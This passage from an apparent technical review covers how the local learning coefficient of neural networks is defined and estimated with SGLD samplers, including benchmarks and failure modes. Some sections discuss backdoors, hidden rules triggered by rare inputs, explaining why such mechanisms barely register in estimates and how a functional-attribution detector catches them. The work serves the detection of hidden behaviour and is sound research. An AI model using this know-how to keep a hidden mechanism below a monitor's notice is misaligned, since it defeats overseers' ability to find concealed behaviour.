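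*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) uses a stricter version. It also compares networks with a reference network and keeps the tolerance finite, but it requires agreement within that tolerance on every possible input instead of on average. Bushnaq wanted a bound on prediction error that still holds when the inputs no longer resemble the training data. Under this bound, a Bayesian learner does at most slightly worse than any chosen reference network, and the allowed gap grows as the share of weight settings that agree with the reference shrinks. Requiring agreement on every input comes close to the strongest sense of "same behaviour", but *From SLT to AIT* leaves open whether the sampling methods used for the LLC could estimate that share in practice.

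### Rules that never act on the chosen inputs

Averages over a dataset leave out any inputs the dataset does not contain. *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error*, a forum discussion, makes this complaint about singular learning theory as a whole, because the theory treats all the weight settings that remain after training as one hypothesis, although some of them may behave quite differently on other inputs. (RLCT is another name for the learning coefficient.)

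*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) defines a data-refined LLC, which lets a researcher use the loss on any distribution of inputs, for example computer code instead of general text. The definition requires the network to be at a minimum of the new loss, which training on different data does not guarantee. The behavioural loss would meet that condition on any inputs.

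No choice of loss helps if the relevant inputs are missing. Suppose a network has a rule, with its own weights, that it applies only to inputs containing a certain trigger. If none of the chosen inputs contains the trigger, the rule's weights have no effect on the loss and add nothing to the LLC. The LLC is therefore the same whether the rule would give a harmless answer, a dangerous one or noise.

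Now let triggered inputs make up a fraction p of the data, and let h be a change to the rule's answer. With squared error, the behavioural loss is

L_B = (1 − p) · K(u) + p · h²

where K(u) is the loss of the main part, with weights u, on the other inputs. A separate squared term adds 1/2 to the LLC, and a positive factor in front of it makes no difference, as Lžičař proves in a more general form. The exact LLC is therefore higher by 1/2 for any p above zero. One triggered input in a trillion has the same effect as one in two.

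At a finite tolerance, p matters a great deal. If p is one in a million and h ranges from −1 to 1, the extra term never exceeds 0.000001. With a tolerance of 0.001, the rule's answer can vary over its whole range with almost no effect on the loss, and λ(ε) is practically the same as without the trigger. Similarly, Chen and Murfet (2025) prove in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, under some assumptions, that estimates from real networks are insensitive to patterns in the data below a certain strength.

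Even an exact LLC on data that include the trigger may not distinguish a network with the rule from one without it. The calculation above compared one network on two sets of data, but someone looking for hidden behaviour wants to compare two networks. Suppose the answer to a triggered input is a·b, where the weight a detects the trigger and b sets the answer. With the rule present, say at a = b = 1, the behavioural loss on triggered inputs is (ab − 1)². With the rule absent, at a = b = 0, it is a²b². The rule's weights contribute 1/2 to the LLC in both cases. If the rule has two outputs, ab₁ and ab₂, its weights contribute 1 when it is present and 1/2 when all three are zero. Whether the LLC differs between the two networks therefore depends on the number of outputs, as it did for the small linear networks of the previous section.

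The argument about missing triggers assumes that the rule shares no weights with ordinary behaviour. If it does share them, it may constrain them in a way that can be measured on ordinary inputs. Scherlis and Belrose found something similar when they trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on an altered loss that also rewarded it for doing badly on a separate "poison" set. The volume of its neighbourhood was smaller than that of a normally trained classifier, even when they measured both on clean training images, where the two networks' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. But the poisoned network also did worse on ordinary images that it had not seen, so testing it on fresh images would have revealed the difference. They hope that future versions of the method will be able to detect backdoors (hidden rules that act only when a trigger is present).

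Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that a backdoor must sit mainly in directions where the loss on clean data is flat, because it has to leave performance on clean inputs intact. Their detector samples many weight settings around the trained network and records how the loss on each input fluctuates. Losses on inputs that rely on the same mechanism should fluctuate together, so an input is suspect if its loss does not follow that of any trusted example. For the input under test, the method uses the network's own answer as the label, much as the behavioural loss does.

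Across seven attacks and four image datasets, the method achieved an average defence effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its scores separated triggered from clean inputs almost perfectly for several types of backdoor, including some designed to evade detectors that examine a network's internal activity. Varying the weights can therefore reveal a dormant mechanism, but only if someone supplies an input that activates it. The detector scores inputs one at a time and does not search for unknown triggers. It also relies on correlations between losses, which contain information that averaging into a single coefficient removes.

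### Implementation charts

Wang and colleagues also define the weight-refined LLC, in which only some of the weights vary, and apply it to single components such as an attention head. Lžičař generalises the idea, and his paper gives the clearest account of how much the result depends on which weight changes are considered.

Each of his *implementation charts* is a family of small changes to a network's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. All charts for a given set of predictions pass through the same starting point but differ in which changes they allow. A chart's *active dimension* is the number of independent changes to the predictions that it allows, to first order. This equals the rank of the Hessian if the loss is the average KL divergence from the starting predictions.

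For addition modulo p, the table has p² entries, one for each pair (a, b). Each entry consists of p scores, one for each possible answer y. Adding the same amount to all p scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so each entry has p − 1 independent changes that affect them. The table's rank is therefore p²(p − 1). Under the shared rule, an answer's score depends only on y − a − b modulo p, the difference between that answer and the right one. This rule has p adjustable numbers, and adding the same amount to all of them again has no effect, so its rank is p − 1. With p = 7, the table's rank is 294 and the shared rule's is 6.

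Lžičař's main theorem extends this count to any mechanism that treats inputs alike because of a symmetry. An *orbit* is a set of items that the symmetry turns into one another. A shared mechanism has one adjustable score for each orbit of input–output pairs, and each orbit of inputs accounts for one combination without effect:

rank = (number of input–output orbits) − (number of input orbits)

In modular addition, the symmetry shifts a by any amount s, b by any amount t, and y by s + t. These shifts can turn any pair (a, b) into any other, so there is one input orbit. They never change y − a − b, so there are p input–output orbits, and the formula again gives p − 1. For these two charts, the LLC is exactly half the rank, so for p = 7 it is 147 for the table and 3 for the rule, even though both start from identical predictions on every input.

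### One trained network with two ranks

The gap of 144 between those coefficients, which a detector could use, depends on keeping the rule's changes shared across entries. If every entry can change independently, the shared rule is just a table whose entries happen to follow a pattern. Neighbouring tables that break the pattern are as close as those that preserve it, and the rank at that point is p²(p − 1) again.

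Lžičař confirmed this on trained networks. He trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 64 units on all p² pairs, using softened targets that give the right answer a probability of 0.77 instead of 1 when p = 7. He measured the rank of this network with all weights free, and again after keeping only the part of each prediction change that fits the shared rule. He then trained a second network whose architecture enforces the sharing. All runs reached 100% accuracy.

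| p | Training runs | Ordinary network, all weights free | Same network, shared changes only | Network with built-in sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 294 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 2 | 1,210 | 10 | 10 |

The ranks match the theory in every run, but they contain no information about what the ordinary network learned. Lžičař found the same ranks in untrained networks with random weights, for p = 5 and p = 7, because the ranks follow from the architecture and the choice of chart. He concludes that the table validates the measurement but is not evidence that any modular structure emerged.

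The ordinary network's rank of 294 is the largest possible for p = 7, so it can adjust each of its predictions independently. He also proves that redundant weights leave the LLC unchanged when they only add other ways to make the same adjustments. The exact LLC with all weights free is therefore 147 for every network of full rank that fits the softened targets exactly, whether it uses a table or a rule. With the behavioural loss, measured by KL divergence over all 49 pairs, even the untrained networks have an LLC of 147. Because these exact values are equal, a better estimator could not make the LLC distinguish the networks.

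A network needs many weights to be in this position. The network for p = 7 has 5,575 weights and 294 independent changes. For p = 101 there would be more than a million such changes, and a network with fewer weights than that cannot make them all independently, so its LLC may depend on the solution it has found.

Exact sharing is also fragile, because the slightest deviation from the shared rule can raise the rank. Lžičař therefore recommends looking at the sizes of the Hessian's eigenvalues instead of counting those above zero. In one network built to be almost shared, with p = 7, the sixth eigenvalue was 0.15 and the seventh 0.000014. Someone who ignores very small eigenvalues would still count six directions, much as someone working at a finite tolerance would ignore the quadratic term in c²w² + w⁴.

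Even where the Hessian's rank is informative, half the rank is generally only a lower bound on the LLC, because the Hessian does not capture higher-order terms. Lžičař gives the example of the losses u² + s⁴ and u² + s⁶, which both have rank 1 but have LLCs of 3/4 and 2/3.

### Testing charts on compiled transformers

Since predictions do not determine the right chart, Lžičař asks whether experiments on a network's internals can support one chart over another. He used transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from short programs, so their workings are known. Two programs mark each place where an *a* comes directly before a *b*, one by checking the pair jointly and the other by combining two separate checks. They agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters.

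For each of four intermediate steps in these programs, the compiler specifies two directions in the network's internal activity that carry the step's result. A chart varies the strength of each direction in a pair separately. Lžičař switched off the compiler's two directions and recorded how the network's scores changed. He then fitted different charts to this response on three quarters of the sequences and measured their errors on the rest. The compiler's chart had almost no error, while charts built from other named pairs of directions had relative errors of at least 0.67. The best of 500 random pairs for each step had errors between 0.009 and 0.058.

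The compiler's chart had an advantage because the response to be explained came from switching off its own directions. The test also never compares the two programs with each other, so it doesn't show that charts can be used to distinguish the joint check from the separate ones.

Lžičař's negative controls narrow the result further. At the final output step of each program, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's. When he let each chart mix its two directions freely instead of only varying their strengths, at least 99.8% of the random pairs matched the compiler's at three of the four intermediate steps. This somewhat wider choice of permitted changes made right and wrong accounts of those three steps indistinguishable.

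## Estimating the coefficient in a trained network

Once a researcher has chosen the loss, the inputs and the permitted weight changes, the LLC is a definite number. But nobody can compute the volume that defines it for a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Starting from the trained weights w*, they take many small random steps, record the loss at each one, and compute

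λ̂ = nβ · (mean loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of examples and β is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the loss counts. The estimate is low if disturbing the weights barely raises the loss.

The formula follows from the volume law. The steps are designed to sample from a tempered posterior, in which weights with excess loss e count in proportion to exp(−nβ·e). If the multiplicity is 1, the volume of weights with excess loss near e is proportional to e^(λ−1). The mean excess loss is then

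∫ e · e^(λ−1) · exp(−nβe) de / ∫ e^(λ−1) · exp(−nβe) de = λ/(nβ)

and multiplying by nβ gives λ. The same relation helps in reading published estimates. An estimate of 60 at nβ = 30, for example, means that the sampled networks had an average loss 2 higher than the trained network's, and they may no longer have been able to do the task.

### The update rule and its settings

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient descent. Each step changes the weights by

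Δw = (η/2) · [−nβ · ∇L_m(w) + γ · (w* − w)] + noise

where ∇L_m is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of m examples. The gradient term moves the weights downhill, and the γ term pulls them back towards w*. The noise is a fresh random number for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with variance η. If the steps are small and numerous enough, the weights visit each region roughly in proportion to exp(−nβ·L(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2).

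The step size η must be small enough to keep the sampler stable but large enough for it to explore. The localisation strength γ keeps the samples near w*, but if it is too high, they reflect the pull towards w* instead of the loss. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient but takes more computation. Researchers usually run several *chains*, separate series of steps from the same w*, to see how much the estimate varies by chance. Each chain starts with no excess loss, so its early steps would bias the average downwards, and researchers discard them as *burn-in*.

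*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a full set of values for transformers with 2.65 million weights. The table compares these values with settings from *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same kind of sampler to measure how networks respond to changes in their data. One of the networks in that paper models grids of occupied and empty sites, and the other predicts the motion of colliding grains.

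| Setting | Carroll and colleagues | Hitchcock and colleagues, grids | Hitchcock and colleagues, grains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size η | 0.00005 | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 |
| nβ | 30 | 50 | 1,385 |
| Localisation strength γ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Batch size m | 1,024 | 256 | 128 |
| Chains | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Steps per chain | 4,000 | 10,240 | 2,000 |
| Steps discarded | 2,500 | 9,728 | 1,800 |

Lau and colleagues run SGLD and average the batch losses already computed for its gradient steps. On a small ReLU network, they compared this method with a sampler that uses the whole dataset and corrects its numerical errors at every step. The two gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster.

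### Why nβ is far below its theoretical value

The recommended value in Watanabe's theory is β = 1/log n. With 100,000 examples, this makes nβ about 8,700, roughly 290 times the value of 30 that Carroll and colleagues used. Chen and Murfet explain that Watanabe's theorem also holds for any fixed multiple of 1/log n, and that researchers choose other values because the sampler behaves better. But the theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, so it does not guarantee an accurate estimate at 100,000 examples, where nβ = 30 corresponds to a multiple of about 0.0035.

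Low values of nβ are easier to work with because higher values need smaller steps, and more of them. Suppose that moving the weights a distance h in one direction raises the loss by c·h². Apart from the noise, each step multiplies h by 1 − η(2nβc + γ)/2, so the chain diverges if η(2nβc + γ) exceeds 4. At Carroll and colleagues' step size, the chain is stable for c up to about 1,300 when nβ is 30, but only up to about 4.6 when nβ is 8,700.

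A low nβ also makes the sampler measure the landscape at a coarser tolerance. Chen and Murfet compare the inverse temperature to a resolution dial. For the loss w₁²w₂², whose exact LLC is 1/2, even perfect sampling with both weights kept between −1 and 1 gives an estimate of 0.31 at nβ = 30 and 0.41 at nβ = 10,000, because the effect of the logarithm in the volume law fades slowly as nβ grows. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses this loss as a test case and treats the localisation radius as a choice of scale too.

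### Weak directions and rarely used mechanisms

A direction with loss c·h² adds exactly 1/2 to the LLC, however small c is. Its contribution to the estimate does depend on c. Under the sampling distribution, h has a probability proportional to exp(−nβch² − γh²/2), a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβc + γ). The mean excess loss is c times this variance, so after multiplying by nβ, the direction contributes

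nβc / (2nβc + γ)

This is close to 1/2 when 2nβc is much larger than γ, and close to zero when 2nβc is much smaller. The table gives values for γ = 0.01. Its last column shows the result of applying the plain update rule to a single direction, with Carroll and colleagues' step size, chain length and burn-in.

| c | Long chain, nβ = 8,700 | Long chain, nβ = 30 | 4,000 steps, nβ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
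| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.31 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.005 |
| 0.00001 | 0.473 | 0.028 | 0.00005 |
| 0.000001 | 0.318 | 0.003 | 0.000005 |

Rarely used mechanisms produce weak directions of this kind. In the trigger example of the previous section, a rule that acts on a fraction p of the inputs adds p·h² to the loss, so c equals p. If the rule acts on one input in 100,000, it contributes only 0.028 to the estimate, less than 6% of the exact value, even in a long chain at nβ = 30. With batches of 1,024, only about one batch in a hundred contains a triggered input. A steady estimate is therefore weak evidence that a network has not acquired a rarely used mechanism.

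Raising nβ or lowering γ makes such a mechanism easier to detect, but the sampler then becomes less stable or moves further from w*. A researcher who knows which inputs activate the mechanism can include more of them in the data. If half the inputs activate it, c is 0.5 and its contribution is almost exactly 1/2.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) applies the same formula to whole components of a network by adding up one term for each eigenvalue of the Hessian. The network is Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, and the task is closing nested brackets. The eigenvalues showed no gap between steep and flat directions. Raising the ratio nβ/γ from 10,000 to 1,000,000 increased the calculated estimates about sixteenfold, roughly as the 0.6 power of the ratio. No setting in that range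 captured every constrained direction, so the size of an estimate for such a network means little without its settings.

### Chain length and preconditioning

The last column of the table is lower because the chains are too short for these directions. A chain starts at h = 0 and takes on the order of 1/(η(2nβc + γ)) steps to spread out fully. At Carroll and colleagues' settings, this is about 3,300 steps for c = 0.1 and 1.9 million for c = 0.00001. Most of their chains had levelled off, which suggests that steeper directions dominated their estimates. But the weak directions add too little at each step to produce a visible slope, so a chain can look level before they have been counted.

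The steepest direction limits the step size, so the sampler explores flat directions very slowly. *RMSProp preconditioning* reduces this problem by giving weights with small gradients larger steps. It keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient, multiplies that weight's step size by 1/(√v + δ), and scales the variance of the noise to match. Hitchcock and colleagues replace 1% of the running average at each step and set δ to 0.001, so no step size grows by more than a factor of a thousand. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* also uses a preconditioned sampler.

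Preconditioning makes a chain settle faster but is not meant to change the distribution it settles into, so at best it would raise the values in the last column of the table to those in the column before it. It also treats each weight separately, so it helps less when a flat direction combines many weights that are individually steep.

### How estimates go wrong

**Diverging chains.** If the step size is too large, the *loss trace* (the loss plotted against the step number) has spikes or shoots up until the numbers overflow. Smaller numerical errors can inflate the estimate less visibly. Lau and colleagues therefore compute how likely an exact sampler would be to accept each step, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower value calls for a smaller step size. (Their appendix recommends a larger one, apparently a slip.)

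**Drifting loss traces.** In a healthy trace, the loss rises from its value at w* and then fluctuates around a stable level. If it is still rising when the chain ends, the estimate is too low, and Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow rise can mean a significant underestimate. Carroll and colleagues compared the loss over the first tenth of the retained steps with the loss over the last half. The difference was below 1% of the mean for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% for 22. The Geweke diagnostic, a standard statistical test, indicated that most chains were far from convergence, but Carroll and colleagues disregarded it as oversensitive to tiny trends.

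Drift can change the absolute values of the estimates much more than their ranking. In about 90% of the component estimates that Ji and colleagues checked, the loss was still rising during the last 60 steps. Averaging only those steps, instead of the whole chain, typically raised the estimates by a factor of 1.9 but hardly changed the ranking of the components (a correlation of 0.994).

**Negative estimates.** The exact LLC is never negative, so a negative estimate means that the chain reached weights with a lower loss than w*. Either w* was not at a minimum or the chain moved to a better solution. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports negative values caused by chains moving to better solutions, which happened because the same step size had to be used for every solution that training might visit. Smaller steps helped but required longer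 chains. Estimation can be especially difficult for very small parts of a network. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 147 ± 2 for one block of a small network, but only negative values for a single inactive unit in it, and found no settings that worked.

Ji and colleagues found that chains run with the settings from their sweep moved Pythia-1B's weights by several times their typical size, and the sampled networks could no longer do the task. The full network's average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 before sampling to 10.56 during it, close to the 10.83 that uniform guessing among all 50,304 tokens would give. When they switched off the loss gradient, which made the chain little more than a random walk, the loss was 11.59. This control is a useful test for any estimate. If the result is similar without the gradient, the estimate mostly measures how the network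 responds to large random disturbances.

The standard settings of a widely used software library did no better in their tests. With γ = 100 and nβ = 636, the chains still moved too far, and at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative because the gradient was in effect fine-tuning the network. Keeping the weights close enough to preserve the predictions would have required a γ of about 700,000, at which the loss barely affects the samples. Ji and colleagues instead drew random weight displacements directly, kept those that left the predictions nearly unchanged, and weighted them by their loss. Their tests used one bracket task and chains of only 160 steps, so the results do not discredit every estimate for models of this size. Urdshals and colleagues' estimates for Pythia models did track how far the models could be compressed.

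The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but the formula gives a number for any weights, including those of a half-trained network. Carroll and colleagues obtained stable estimates for such checkpoints after careful calibration. Chen and Murfet's explanation is that if the sampler is insensitive to weak patterns in the data, the network only needs to be near a minimum for the strong ones. A stable estimate would then describe the network on a simplified version of the data. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by using a behavioural loss, for which every checkpoint is a minimum.

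The estimate depends on many settings, so a researcher who expects it to change at a certain point in training could adjust them until it does, and readers could not tell from the final plot. One safeguard is to choose the settings by criteria that do not involve the expected result. Carroll and colleagues tried a grid of values on a few checkpoints and looked for a range where the estimate did not depend on the step size. Within that range, they chose the highest workable nβ and then the largest step size. Ji and colleagues used six checkpoints to choose the settings for their local measurements and left those six out of their statistics, which covered the other 148.

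Discarding failed runs can also introduce bias. In a study of image classifiers, Lau and colleagues removed negative and diverging estimates by hand. They say these were too rare to affect the curves, but if failures cluster around a particular stage of training, removing them could hide a real change. Hitchcock and colleagues searched for one setting that produced healthy traces at every checkpoint they selected, and they consider it an open question whether this procedure is robust.

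### Keeping comparisons fair

Two estimates are comparable only if they use the same loss, data, nβ, γ, step size, preconditioning, batch size, chain length and burn-in. The models themselves may be trained under different conditions. Lau and colleagues varied the training penalty on large weights but left it out of the loss used for sampling. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* similarly uses one fixed loss to compare models trained with different settings.

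Using the same sampling settings for every network can still bias a comparison between them. If a network's chains settle slowly, its estimate is too low, so it can look simpler than it is. Carroll and colleagues describe their shared settings as a compromise, and the final checkpoints of some runs had not fully converged.

The scale of the weights can also distort a comparison. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the exact LLC unchanged but can change the estimate. The loss then curves 10,000 times less sharply in the incoming weights, so a direction among them with c = 0.1 becomes one with c = 0.00001. In a long chain with nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, that direction's contribution to the estimate falls from 0.499 to 0.028. Directions among the outgoing weights become steeper, but their contributions cannot rise above 1/2.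 The estimate could therefore fall during training, giving a false alarm, even though the network's algorithm had not changed.

Lau and colleagues rescaled a small network in this way over eight orders of magnitude, and their estimates stayed constant, but they had set the preconditioning by hand to match each rescaling. That is impossible when nobody knows how the scale has changed. Ji and colleagues measure displacements relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix at the final checkpoint. A given displacement is then the same change of weights at every checkpoint, but rescaling during training still affects the estimates. It therefore helps to report the size of the weights alongside them.

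### What estimation costs

A sampling step takes about as much computation as a training step with the same batch size. Carroll and colleagues used 32,000 steps for each estimate, and estimation took about an hour per training run on a TPU, a specialised AI chip. Lau and colleagues report using about 287 GPU-hours for 208 experiments on image classifiers, including training. They needed additional computing to find good settings, but say it was not a significant share of the total.

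Measuring a network can take more computing than training it. Hitchcock and colleagues trained their grid model on about 17 million examples, but their sampler processes about 31 million for one measurement at one checkpoint. Estimating components separately multiplies the computing. Ji and colleagues made 49,588 estimates, covering every component, every layer and the full model at 154 checkpoints on two versions of the task. To make this feasible, they ran two chains of 160 steps for each attention head, a hundredth of the steps that Carroll and colleagues used for one estimate.

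## Checking estimates where the true value is known

A chain with a flat loss trace can still give a wrong estimate. The direct test is to run the sampler on a network whose exact LLC is known, but there are few such networks. Calculating the exact value requires a change of coordinates. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that one exists, but finding it usually takes new mathematics for each family of models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* lists mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and Bayesian networks among the families with exact results. According to Lau and colleagues, the only realistic family of wide and deep networks with a known exact LLC is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another with no nonlinearity between them.

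### Aoyagi's formula for linear networks

Many different settings of the weights in a deep linear network compute the same linear map. In 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi derived the lowest LLC among them. Her formula covers layers of any width, but it is simpler when every layer has the same width d. Let N be the number of layers and r the rank of the map, meaning the number of independent directions that get through the whole network. With Δ = d − r, the lowest LLC is

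λ = r(2d − r)/2 + [(N + 1)Δ² + a(N − a)] / (4N)

where a is the remainder of Δ on division by N. For a single layer this comes to d²/2, the value for a regular model with d² weights. Extra layers add weights but lower the LLC. If the map is zero and the width is 100, the lowest LLC is 5,000 with one layer, 3,750 with two and 2,525 with a hundred, although the hundred-layer network has a million weights.

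For two layers of width 2 and a map of zero, the formula gives 12/8 = 3/2. We can check this by counting conditions on the weights, because Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found that the LLC of a linear network is always half such a count. With suitably scaled inputs, the loss is the sum of the squared entries of the product W₂W₁. Setting either layer to zero makes the product zero and places four conditions on the weights. The product is also zero if the first layer's outputs all lie along one direction and the second layer maps that direction to zero. This takes only three conditions, one to make the first layer's determinant zero and two for the second layer. Both arrangements are possible near the all-zero weights, so the smaller count applies and the LLC is 3/2.

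Now let W₁ be the identity matrix and W₂ zero. Any first layer close to the identity passes on both input directions, so the output stays at zero only if all four entries of W₂ are zero. These four conditions give an LLC of 2. Both networks output zero for every input, so they are another pair with identical behaviour and different exact LLCs.

### The benchmark

Lau and colleagues used Aoyagi's formula to test SGLD on linear networks with up to 100 million weights. They chose weights at random and compared each estimate with the lowest LLC among all weights that compute the same map, which may be less than the LLC at the chosen weights. In the example above, a correct estimate of 2 at the identity and zero would have seemed a third too high. Their estimates still closely matched the theoretical values, even when they first trained the network by gradient descent instead of starting from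 an exact solution.

Hitchcock and Hoogland avoid this problem with a benchmark of weights whose exact LLC is known. They start with layers of zeros and ones, with at most a single 1 in each row and column, so that each layer passes on some coordinates and drops the others. For "special" weights, every layer passes on only the same r coordinates. These weights attain the lowest LLC for their map, so Aoyagi's formula applies. For "generic" weights, each layer passes on a random selection, so a coordinate may get through several layers before a later one drops it. Generic weights are on average less degenerate. Their LLC depends on the rank of every stretch of consecutive layers, and Hitchcock and Hoogland compute it by solving a series of integer optimisation problems. Finally, they mix the coordinates between layers with random invertible matrices, which hides the zeros and ones but leaves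 the LLC unchanged.

The networks with special weights come in four size classes, from about 100,000 to about 100 million weights, with up to 40 layers and widths of up to 3,000. Those with generic weights have at most about 10,000, because larger networks involve too many optimisation problems to solve. Each experiment uses 100 random problems and one chain of 50,000 steps per problem, of which the first 45,000 are burn-in. The inverse temperature β has its theoretical value of 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for n = 1 million examples.

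The five samplers are SGLD and four related methods. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and an Adam-style version give each weight its own step size, and the Adam-style version also averages recent gradients. SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum, so a chain keeps some of its speed from one step to the next. Hitchcock and Hoogland plot the errors instead of tabulating them, so the table gives only their direction. The table covers the small networks, where both kinds of weights are available.

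| Sampler | Generic weights (less degenerate) | Special weights (more degenerate) |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Accurate | Too low, more scattered |
| RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD | Too high, little scatter | At most slightly too high, more scattered |
| Adam-style SGLD | Too high, little scatter | At most slightly too high, more scattered |
| SGHMC | Accurate | Accurate, more scattered |
| SGNHT | Accurate | Accurate, more scattered |

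Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates at generic weights. The momentum samplers did best in these small networks, but the RMSProp and Adam versions did better in larger ones, where only special weights were available. With 10 million weights, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes where SGLD's average error was near zero. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was smaller at 100 million weights and less clear at 100,000.

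For the comparison in the table, Hitchcock and Hoogland chose each sampler's step size by how accurately it recovered the known true value. This isn't possible for a transformer, where the true value is unknown, so it helps if a sampler gives clear signs that its step size is too large. The RMSProp version does this, with spikes in the loss trace and estimates far above half the number of weights, which is the maximum possible true value. The Adam version gets worse gradually, with no obvious warning.

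The benchmark does not directly test detection, because Hitchcock and Hoogland draw a new depth, width, rank and map for each problem, so the special and generic weights they compare do not compute the same function. Their results show how accurate the estimates are, but not whether they can distinguish networks with the same outputs on all inputs. Their construction would allow such a test if the architecture and map were fixed and only the directions each layer passes on were varied. The errors in the table suggest that the estimates would distinguish many pairs of such networks. SGLD gives values that are too low where the LLC is low, and the preconditioned versions give values that are too high where it is high, so both errors widen the gap. But a sampler whose error depends on the kind of degeneracy could also raise a false alarm by giving different estimates for two networks with the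 same LLC.

### Whether the order survives

Someone tracking a network through training may only need to know whether the LLC went up or down. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore count how often a sampler puts two networks in the right order. In the larger classes, the RMSProp and Adam versions ordered networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. They also ordered networks well at some step sizes too small to give accurate values, which supports the common practice of trusting comparisons more than absolute values.

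Most of these comparisons are probably easy, though. In the class with about 10 million weights, Aoyagi's formula gives LLCs from about 66,000 to 1.9 million, depending on the depth, width and rank. The LLCs of two checkpoints of one network may differ by only a few per cent, so a sampler that can order the benchmark's networks might not order the checkpoints correctly.

*Exact Algebraic Computation* provides a harder test. Its algorithm finds the exact LLC when the loss behaves like a polynomial in two weights. The test networks use the same 2 × 2 matrix in every layer, with entries θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁² (twice) and θ₂², and raise each signal to a fixed power between layers. When θ₁ and θ₂ are both zero, all the networks output zero.

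With one layer, the loss behaves like (θ₁ + θ₂)² + 2θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴. If we substitute u = θ₁ + θ₂, it behaves like u² + θ₁⁴, so the LLC is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Without the substitution, both weights seem to have ordinary quadratic terms, which would make the LLC 1. The algorithm looks for substitutions of this kind, and the paper proves a limit on how many it can need. The table compares the algorithm's results with SGLD estimates from five chains of 10,000 steps.

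| Layers | Power 2, exact | Power 2, SGLD | Power 3, exact | Power 3, SGLD | Power 4, exact | Power 4, SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.750 | 0.677 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 0.188 | 0.081 | 0.150 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.007 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | – | – | – | – |

Every estimate is too low, by between 10% and 75%. Among networks with the same power, the estimates fall with depth, as the exact values do. Three pairs of networks with different powers are in the wrong order. For example, the two-layer network with power 3 has a higher LLC than the one with power 4 (0.188 against 0.150) but a lower estimate (0.081 against 0.093). In all three pairs the exact values differ by a factor of 1.4 or less, so SGLD ordered the networks correctly when the differences were large, but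 not always when they were small.

These estimates all use the same settings, and the chains were probably too short. With five layers and power 2, the loss rises as the 62nd power of θ₁ + θ₂, so it stays close to zero until that sum approaches 1. At the step size used, random noise moves each weight by only about 0.3 in 10,000 steps. Better settings might remove much of the error, but someone who didn't know the exact values would have had no obvious reason to try other settings.

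The algorithm could also provide a small check on estimates in large nonlinear networks. If a researcher freezes all but two weights, it can compute the exact weight-refined LLC for those two, provided that the loss behaves like a polynomial in them.

### Upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer

Kurumadani's upper bounds cover networks with one hidden layer and many common activation functions. Each weight of a working unit adds 1 to twice the bound. A shopping analogy that comes with the bounds explains the spare units' contribution. Their input weights form a budget, and their output weights set the number of items wanted. Each item is an independent way for the spare units to affect the output, and its price is the power of the input weights at which that effect first appears. The spare units' contribution is the number of items the budget can buy, including fractions.

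In the earlier example with two tanh units, the spare unit's budget of 1 covers a whole item when its input weight is zero, but only half an item when its input weight equals the working unit's. This is why the LLC is lower in the second case.

For networks with one input, the upper bounds match the exact values where those are known. In other cases the bounds can be loose. For example, for two linear layers of width 2 that compute zero, the bound at the all-zero weights is 2, but the exact value is 3/2. Any estimate above the bound must be wrong, but in this example an estimate could be nearly a third too high without exceeding it.

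### Why no theorem guarantees the estimates

Tests against exact values are especially important because these samplers are not mathematically guaranteed to work. The usual proofs for SGLD assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from some point, or impose a similar limit. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. Its gradient can therefore grow like the distance to the power 2N − 1, which meets the assumption only when N = 1, and a single-layer network has no degeneracy.

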